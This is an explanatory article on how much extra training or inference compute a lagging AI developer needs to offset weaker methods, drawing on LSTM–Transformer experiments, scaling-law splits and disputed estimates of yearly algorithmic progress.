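# Can a lagging AI developer buy frontier capability with more compute and weaker methods?

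## Compute, methods and how one can stand in for the other

An AI developer can make a model more capable by using more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations to train or run it, or by improving its methods so that the same number of operations achieves more. Each can partly stand in for the other, so a developer with weaker methods can sometimes match a rival by using more compute. The extra compute needed varies a good deal from task to task and, for some methods, rises with the capability the developer wants to reach.

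Most of the evidence concerns large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well.

### Training compute and inference compute

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A developer uses training compute once, to produce a model. Each task the finished model works on then takes inference compute, whether the developer or a user runs it.

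*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses two standard approximations. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations (FLOP) for each token it writes, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training needs about 6N operations for each token of training text, because it also involves working out how to adjust every parameter after each prediction. By these approximations, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule of thumb, takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and writing a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴. The model could write about four billion such answers before inference had used as much compute as training.

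*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. Pretraining produces a raw model of text, and reinforcement learning then teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. During reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at tasks, and software rewards the good ones. Making these attempts is inference, so the philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), separates inference during training from inference at deployment. The operations used for inference during training count as training compute because they go into making the model.

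### Methods, the frontier and laggards

Methods are everything other than compute that makes a model better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses "algorithm" to include the network's architecture, the procedure for adjusting its parameters and the split of a budget between a larger model and more training text. Methods also include data. The research organisation Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of what people usually call algorithmic progress, so it considers the name a bit of a misnomer.

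Some methods are applied only after the main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys such techniques, including teaching a model to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step and choosing the best of several candidate answers. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. With these techniques, the distinction between methods and compute is less clear. In one of them, a second model rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the best. Anyone can copy this method, but using it multiplies the cost of inference by about 200.

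The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given moment, and the leading model can differ between fields. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of the organisation's capabilities index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra also led on mathematics, but not on software engineering. A laggard is a developer whose methods need more compute than the leader's for the same result, whether it owns more chips than the leader or fewer.

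### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose a leader uses a new method to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model scores 60% on some test. With an older method, reaching the same score takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The newer method's compute-equivalent gain over the older one is the ratio of these two amounts, which is five. A laggard who has only the older method needs five times as much compute to match the leader. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If the leader spends that much, the laggard must spend $250 million.

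To measure an improvement, Davidson and colleagues train a model with compute C, apply the improvement and record the performance. They then estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the improvement would perform equally well, and divide C′ by C. Both models must make the best use of their compute that their method allows, or the ratio will reflect wasted compute as well as the difference in methods.

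Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. Measured against the older method, the leader in the example has 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. That is 2.5 times as much as a laggard that uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the older method. If the laggard adopts a method with a gain of two, the same training compute counts as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the gap falls to a factor of 1.25. In an early use of the idea, Hernandez and Brown estimated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, counting both extra operations and better efficiency.

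The measure is convenient, but a single figure can mislead because it depends on the test and the reference method. Davidson and colleagues found that training a model on human examples and preferences improved instruction following more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but brought no improvement on many other language benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve exponentially against one baseline and not at all against another. Many measurements also use pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, which Kaplan notes does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Measurements based on this loss can therefore miss much of the difference between two developers.

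Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes compute even harder to account for. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without making a higher one possible. This seriously limits a leader, but matters much less to a laggard who only wants to catch up.

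### A fixed multiple or a growing one

On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, a better method may shift the whole curve to the left without changing its shape. Every level of capability then takes less compute by the same factor, so a laggard using the old method needs a fixed multiple of the leader's compute, whatever capability it aims for. Alternatively, the better method may make the curve steeper. The old and new curves are then close together at low compute and move apart as compute grows, so the laggard's multiple rises with its target. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of improvement compute-independent and the second compute-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a twofold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP that either stays twofold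 or grows to 1,000-fold by 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose the old and new methods perform equally at some amount of compute C₀, and that above it error falls as a power of compute, with an exponent s times larger for the new method. To match a leader who uses C, a laggard with the old method must use C₀ × (C/C₀)ˢ, which is (C/C₀)ˢ⁻¹ times the leader's compute. The table shows how quickly this multiple grows for invented values, s = 1.25 and C₀ = 10¹⁷ FLOP, and compares it with a fixed multiple of five.

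| Leader spends | Laggard spends, fixed multiple | Laggard spends, growing multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁷ (5 times) | 10¹⁷ (the same) |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 5 × 10²¹ (5 times) | 10²² (10 times) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ (5 times) | 10²⁷ (100 times) |

If the multiple grows with compute, a laggard who compared the two methods only in small experiments would badly underestimate the gap. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to show that scale matters even over a single year. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another, using better methods, with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, a gain of about 3.3. But a model trained with the new methods at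 the 2025 scale might only match one trained with the old methods on 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gain of 2.5. A laggard one year behind would therefore need about 3.3 times as much compute as the leader to match the 2026 model, but only 2.5 times as much to match the weaker one.

In small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, grew with compute. Most of the later refinements they tested gave near-constant gains. A gain can also shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites research on data filtering, the removal of poor text before training, which found that filtering helps at low compute but is best skipped when there is enough compute. A developer lacking a method of that kind would eventually close the gap through compute alone.

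The effect of a steeper curve on a laggard depends on how much compute the laggard has. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has benefited developers with large compute budgets more than small ones, since a small developer who copies a scale-dependent method gets little from it. A laggard with plenty of compute needs many times as much of it while it lacks the method, but is also well placed to find the method. Forethought argues that the advantage of such a method becomes harder to overlook as experiments grow, so that in 2026 even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM.

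### Paying once or paying for every task

A laggard can put its extra compute into a larger training run or into more inference on each task, such as longer reasoning, repeated attempts or a search through possible solutions. The training run is a one-off cost that improves every later answer, while extra inference improves only the answer at hand. As Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* points out, a developer cannot spread the cost of inference over many uses as it can with training. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the right split between the two depends on how many queries the developer expects, how fast the answers must come and whether there is a reliable way to recognise a better answer.

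The number of queries alone can determine whether a smaller training run saves compute overall. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that a model trained with ten times less compute needs about 25 times more inference compute for the same performance, although the token counts reported for one science benchmark, 1.6 million against 111,300, imply a figure nearer 14. A developer that trains with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵ saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the larger model uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, about what a model with 100 billion parameters needs to write 5,000 tokens. At the 25-fold rate, the smaller model uses 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP more for an equally good answer, so the training saving is used up after about 375 million answers. A group that wants a thousand mathematical proofs would stay far below that number. ChatGPT, which has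 close to a billion weekly users according to Epoch AI, would pass it within a week if each user asked one question.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines the same trade-off by comparing a small model with one about 14 times larger and calculating how much extra inference the small model can use for the same total compute. By its formula, a developer who expects to generate about a sixth as many tokens as it used in pretraining can spend some 258 times the usual inference compute on each task, but only 16 times if it expects to generate 22 times as many tokens as it used in pretraining. The small model with extra inference generally did better on easy and medium questions, and when the expected volume of generated tokens was low. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model was usually the better use of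 compute. So a developer who wants only a few hard results is better off using extra inference only if those results are already within the weaker model's reach.

A buyer can also choose which tasks get more inference compute. Ord's Forethought essay describes a user who applies 1,000 times the normal amount to one deep mathematical problem and the normal amount to everything else, whereas a tenfold larger pretraining run increases the compute needed for every task. A laggard who plans to rely on extra inference should train differently from the start. Roberts and colleagues fitted scaling laws to over 100 models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, and found that a developer who expects to draw many attempts per problem should build a smaller model and train it on far more text than usual. With 140 billion operations per token, a developer can run a model with 70 billion parameters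 once or a model with one billion parameters 70 times.

### What depends on the exchange

How long a lead lasts depends on how much extra compute a rival needs to make up for weaker methods. Better methods protect a leader only while rivals can neither learn them nor afford the compute to do without them. A rich rival can afford five times the compute the leader needs, but it may not be able to afford a multiple that keeps growing with the capability it is aiming for, unless its budget grows faster.

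The question also matters to legislators, because several laws use training compute to identify the models or developers that need oversight. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* lists the European Union's AI Act, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a US executive order, since rescinded, with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and a California law that combines compute with revenue. Training compute doesn't reflect better methods or heavy use of inference. Ord raises the possibility that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could, with 10,000 times more inference, perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The closer real models can come to that gain, the more models that need oversight these laws will miss.

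Davidson and colleagues observed in 2023 that few organisations could pay for a frontier training run, while many could afford to enhance a finished model and run it for a single user. Any estimate of how many actors can reach a given capability, including a dangerous one such as help with making biological weapons, therefore has to specify whether an actor must pay to train a frontier model or only to enhance and run a finished one, and how many tasks the model must run.

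## Old architectures given more compute

One direct way to test whether compute can replace a missing method is to train an outdated kind of model and measure how much more compute it needs to match a newer one. Gundlach and colleagues did this with the LSTM, which the Transformer began to replace around 2017. They wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they could account for less than a 100-fold improvement.

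An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. Each step depends on the one before, so training is hard to spread over many processors, and details from far back in the text tend to fade. A Transformer uses self-attention to compare each token directly with all the earlier ones, and it processes every token of a training text at once. This suits parallel hardware, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and the extra computation is worthwhile only in larger models.

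### The experiments

Gundlach and colleagues trained tiny models on the same web text: Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors. A weak LSTM would have exaggerated the Transformer's advantage, so the team tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) separately for each type of network. They used one-layer LSTMs because two layers did worse at every size. They also didn't randomly disable parts of the network during training, a standard technique for LSTMs, because they found that a small LSTM did much better without it.

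They also ran ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model and measure how much more compute the model then needs. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the largest gain was 1.87-fold. It came from moving normalisation, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range, to an earlier point in each layer. A better rule for adjusting the parameters gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain.

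Multiplying the separate gains in compute efficiency on the way from the LSTM to a modern Transformer predicts a total gain of 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times. For four refinements that came after the first Transformers, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times. A laggard that lacks all four would therefore need only about a third more compute, at least at this scale. Swapping parts one at a time makes each part look more important than it is. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T.

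The 7.9-fold gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer applies at a loss of 5.3. At a lower, and so better, loss of 4.4, the gap was 29-fold. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, it is about 77-fold. The modern Transformer's advantage over an early Transformer, however, hardly changed with scale.

Extending the curves to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352, a better split of compute between model size and training text contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. On that scale, the Transformer and the better split account for 88% of the gain. These figures come from the current version of the paper, while Epoch AI and Forethought discuss an earlier version in which the total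 exceeded 20,000.

### What it costs to match a better method

No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.9. The part above the floor, the reducible loss, falls as a power of compute. Write it as a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one. The laggard matches the leader when the two are equal:

a·C_old^(−α) = b·C_new^(−β)

Solving for the laggard's compute gives

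C_old = (a/b)^(1/α) · C_new^(β/α)

Dividing by C_new gives the laggard's multiple, (a/b)^(1/α) · C_new^(β/α − 1). If the exponents are equal, the multiple does not depend on C_new. If β is larger than α, the multiple grows as the leader uses more compute.

The fitted values are a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the modern Transformer. These give a β/α of about 1.39 and a (a/b)^(1/α) of about 9.4 × 10⁻⁶.

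| Leader's Transformer | Laggard's LSTM at the same loss | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 91 |

(The published exponents are rounded. With them the formula gives multiples of about 7 and 25 at the two losses where the paper reports 7.9 and 29.)

Each time the leader uses ten times more compute, the laggard needs about 24 times more to keep up. Small differences in the exponent also widen the gap as compute grows. The early and modern Transformers have exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as practically the same. If the difference is real, the modern version's advantage would grow to about twofold by 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

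Even if an older method needs only a fixed multiple of the newer one's compute, that multiple can be large because the scaling exponents are so small. If both methods share the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 and the older one has 10% more reducible loss at any given compute, it needs about four times the compute (1.1^(1/0.067)) to match the newer one.

### Splitting compute badly

A laggard with the right architecture can also waste compute by building a model of the wrong size. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would build a model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which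 had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and needed less compute to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, later work has reproduced the result.

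Gundlach and colleagues assumed Hoffmann's loss formula was correct and calculated how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes. At around 10¹⁹ FLOP, it wastes almost none. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a developer following the rule needs 3.7 times as much compute as a rival that uses the better split between parameters and training tokens. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule calls for a model with 6.4 trillion parameters trained on only 260 billion tokens. Their formula gives a multiple of roughly 45 at that scale, so a rival could reach the same loss with about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

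The multiple grows because the model is trained on too little text. Under the Kaplan rule, the amount of text rises only as C^0.27, and the shortage eventually accounts for nearly all the reducible loss. That loss then falls as about C^(−0.076), compared with C^(−0.154) under the better split. The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data and fitted different constants. It is also unclear which rule many developers followed. The better rule has been public since 2022, so a lagging developer can now adopt it for free.

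The source of the mistake in the Kaplan rule also matters for the LSTM result. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the rule and traced it to three details of how Kaplan and colleagues handled small models. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the compute used by the last layer, which is a large share of the total in a small model. They started every run with the same warm-up, a period of gradually increasing step sizes, which was too long for small models. They also did not adjust settings such as the batch size, the amount of text per training step, to the size of the model. Correcting these one by one lowered the exponent for model size from about 0.84 to 0.50, the value Hoffmann and colleagues had found.

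### How far the LSTM result can be trusted

Something similar could have happened with the LSTMs. The field spent years finding good settings for Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs. They accept that a thorough search for better settings at every size might narrow the gap or even change the exponent.

The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data. By the usual approximation, the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, but the fitted LSTM curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. So even the 29-fold gap seems to depend partly on extrapolation. An LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match the best methods of 2023, eight orders of magnitude above anything in the experiment. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale.

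Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger. If the LSTM's curve still passes through its measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain for 2023 ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the curve's coefficient stays fixed, the range is 17 to 2.16 million, although this also changes the losses predicted inside the measured range. The estimate of 3,360 is therefore very rough.

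Results from real 2017 models give the extrapolation some support. Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), compared published translation systems. The best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. From this and a similar comparison, they estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain in compute efficiency, somewhat below the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues get by extending their curves to that period. The gap between LSTMs and Transformers may also depend on text length. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predict tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers do, but fall behind on later ones. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, so longer ones might well have shown a larger gap.

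Several studies have found that better architectures do not change the scaling exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found this across several fields of machine learning, which would mean that a lagging developer needs a fixed multiple of the leader's compute. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found that a single exponent fitted both Transformers and a partly LSTM-based translation model. But it measured the effect of more data rather than more compute, and half of the hybrid model was a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues cite a contrary result from Droppo and Elibol, whose study of speech models found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs.

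In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general features of current language models set the scaling exponents, while details of architecture and data change only the coefficients. This fits the finding that refinements to the Transformer give a nearly constant gain. The exponent could still differ between the LSTM and the Transformer, since Liu and Gore tested their theory on Transformers and think other kinds of model might scale better.

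The largest omission is probably data. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments cannot show how much a laggard loses by having worse text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text gave a 12-fold gain, while better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Their oldest design was a Transformer, so the 3.7-fold gain does not include the move from LSTMs to Transformers. They suspect that careful text selection matters less for large models because these have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well.

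Patel and Han add that better model designs may have been valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory. A laggard that lacks the methods for preventing this is worse off than one that only needs many times more compute, because it cannot use the extra compute.

Gundlach and colleagues also leave out post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. Forethought thinks it rather likely that these techniques benefit strongly from scale, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward it for doing so. But nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from these techniques changes with compute.

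### Methods that look poor in small experiments

Sanderson and colleagues reviewed other methods and found that the largest gains came from those that need a lot of compute. They estimate gains of 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and about 1.7 times each for two refinements that help at any scale. They then tested several methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, roughly doubled the compute needed in the smaller model (a gain of 0.52) and came close to breaking even in the larger one (0.96).

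This is weak evidence on its own. The experiment tested only two model sizes, and a method that was harmful in the smaller model was harmless in the larger one. The claim that it helps at larger scales comes from other research. The supposedly scale-independent methods also varied with size, since three of them together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, concludes that developers with a lot of compute have an advantage in research, because they can test methods that look useless or harmful in small models. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can run experiments at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, far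 more than independent researchers can get. That seems right, but it also means a laggard does not need a full frontier training run to find such a method.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies with higher estimates, one of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

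Forethought also concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a cap on the size of training runs would hold back AI progress for longer than people have assumed, because better methods would do less to make up for the missing compute. It adds that trying to hold back methods while compute keeps growing would work less well, since larger experiments make better methods easier to notice.

### With and without the method

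Suppose a leader trains a Transformer with 10²² FLOP, and a laggard that knows only LSTMs has ten times as much compute. By the fitted curves, the laggard's model would match a Transformer trained with about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a 65th of what the leader used. The laggard would need over 3,000 times the leader's compute to match the leader's model. The exact figures are unreliable for the reasons above, but if the exponents really differ, a laggard cannot make up for the missing method with extra compute for long.

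Once the laggard learns the method, its compute becomes an advantage, because the gains from better methods grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress they study may amount to only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years. A developer with a large compute budget gains a factor of thousands from the same published ideas.

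Every serious laggard already has the Transformer and the better split of compute between model size and training text. If the leaders' unpublished methods resemble the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, a laggard can make up for each one with a modest and nearly fixed amount of extra compute. If some of those methods help more at larger scale, as mixture-of-experts models seem to, the extra compute needed to do without them will grow with every larger model the leaders train.

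## How many times more compute a year's lag costs

A lagging developer usually lacks many methods at once and may not know which ones. Researchers can still estimate how much extra compute it needs to make up for all of them from how fast the training compute required for a given capability falls. If that falls threefold each year, a developer with year-old methods would seem to need three times the leader's compute. But estimates of the yearly factor range from about 3 to 60, and none of them quite measures how much extra compute a lagging developer would need.

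Catch-up progress is how fast the training compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. If one developer first reaches some test score with 10²⁵ FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 10²⁴, catch-up progress was tenfold that year. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods rather than extra compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the models being compared both exist. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to estimate how well an old method would have done with far more compute than anyone gave it.

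### Lines and equations

The simpler way to measure catch-up progress starts with picking a level of capability and listing the models that reached it in order of release. The researcher keeps each model that took less training compute than every earlier one, then plots compute on a logarithmic scale against release date. The slope of a line through these points gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that capability.

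This method needs few assumptions, but each line depends on a handful of models. If a model's training compute is underestimated, that model wrongly becomes a record holder and skews the line. Two models released close together can also imply an absurd rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth as much compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 240 million, in a year.

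The alternative is a statistical model, an equation linking compute, date and capability that researchers fit to all the data at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for loss and let both of its terms shrink with time:

L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−gt) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−ht)

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The loss falls as t grows, even if N and D stay the same. Better methods therefore have the same effect as increasing the model's size at a rate of g/α a year and the amount of training data at h/β a year. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, g/α + h/β a year.

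Ho and colleagues estimated from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Extrapolating this rate produced the 22,000-fold total that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain, but Ho and colleagues warned that they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

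The figure covers only pretraining and stops before the first reasoning models, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, gives a rate of roughly 2 to 6 times a year and attributes it to a 2024 study.

### Estimates from newer models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and on the quality q of its methods:

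C = k·ln F + q

The constant k measures how much capability extra compute brings. To estimate it, the team compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. Only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

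The estimate depends heavily on the model family. The first two Llama generations give yearly factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and their confidence intervals together span 1 to 50. As a check, the team also drew lines through the models that used the least compute in each of ten capability bands, which gave yearly factors from 2 to 400, with a median of 10. A plain regression of capability on compute and date gave 20.

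Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) bases its 60× estimate on fitted lines alone. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. He used models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed to reach a given score fell each year by a factor that ranged from 2 at one score level to about 30,000 at another, with a median of 16. A weighted average of the slopes, favoring the score levels he trusted, came to 57, which he rounded to 60. After taking earlier studies into account, he settled on 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

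Scher checked this against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and did better on most tests. That is an 11-fold saving, close to what a 60-fold annual rate predicts. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, which offsets part of the saving in training compute with a higher cost per task. It generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimated that the run cost $38, against $3.40.

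In February 2026 Anson Ho, who was lead author on both earlier studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. His best guess, counting all stages of training, was about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and noted that no study fully captures progress in post-training, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it.

Prices suggest a slower rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of the cost of reaching a fixed score on science, mathematics and programming tests. For open-weight models, that cost fell about threefold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. This figure measures the efficiency of running models rather than training them, so it is only indirect evidence against the higher figures.

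### The dispute over Scher's figure

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove Scher's result. Many people believe these models used enormous compute to make up for weak methods. A later model can easily match such a model with far less compute, but much of the saving comes from avoiding the first developer's waste. Shah wanted separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. He expected that without the two models, Scher's method would give roughly the same rate as earlier work.

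Scher had already tested how much each model mattered by leaving them out one at a time. Llama 3.1 405B counted at only one score level, where Grok 3 had more influence. The line at that level remained extremely steep without Grok 3. Three other levels involved neither model and still gave factors of 16 to 26 a year. Scher then removed both models and reran the whole analysis. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16.

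Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he thought this was a sizeable drop for two data points. He kept several other objections:

- The results varied so widely, and depended so much on choices that should hardly matter, that he did not trust the method.
- Developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time.
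- Newer models are more likely to be reasoning models, which use more inference compute, so training compute no longer captures the full cost of a result.

Scher agreed that tuning to benchmarks and leaked test questions were limitations, and that nobody should be confident in the exact number. But he noted that even the lower end of his results was generally above the threefold rate he had believed in before. He also replied that inference usually costs too little per task to matter to someone planning serious harm, and cited a study in which a model developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. Shah answered that models were still far from catastrophic abilities and that the cost does matter for ordinary economic tasks. Shah's point seems stronger for a laggard that wants to sell a product, and Scher's for a group that needs a single result.

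By the end, Shah and Scher disagreed less than it had first seemed. Shah thought 3 times a year was too low, and Scher did not claim that 60 was right.

### A prediction that nobody can score

Shah and Scher both forecast how much training compute it would take to roughly match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year later. This Chinese model, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Shah predicted that the model that reached 65 with the least training compute would use around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 13 times less, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with a wider interval.

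The date has passed, but the index changed too much for anyone to score the forecasts as written. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that version 4.0 replaced several tests the best models had mastered, and that top scores fell from 73 to around 50. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tasks for AI agents and made some tests harder. On 4 September, less than four weeks before the deadline, it added two more tests and dropped a science test that models had saturated. In August the best model scored 63, according to Artificial Analysis, so no model at any price scored 65 on the version of the index then in use.

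The spirit of the forecast is easier to judge, though only roughly. The best open-weight model scored 42 on version 4.0, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, so DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored at most 42. In August 2026 Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reported a score of 52 for Qwen 3.8 27B, which has only 27 billion parameters. The tests had changed again by then, but a score at least ten points higher on a harder index suggests that this small model is clearly better than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

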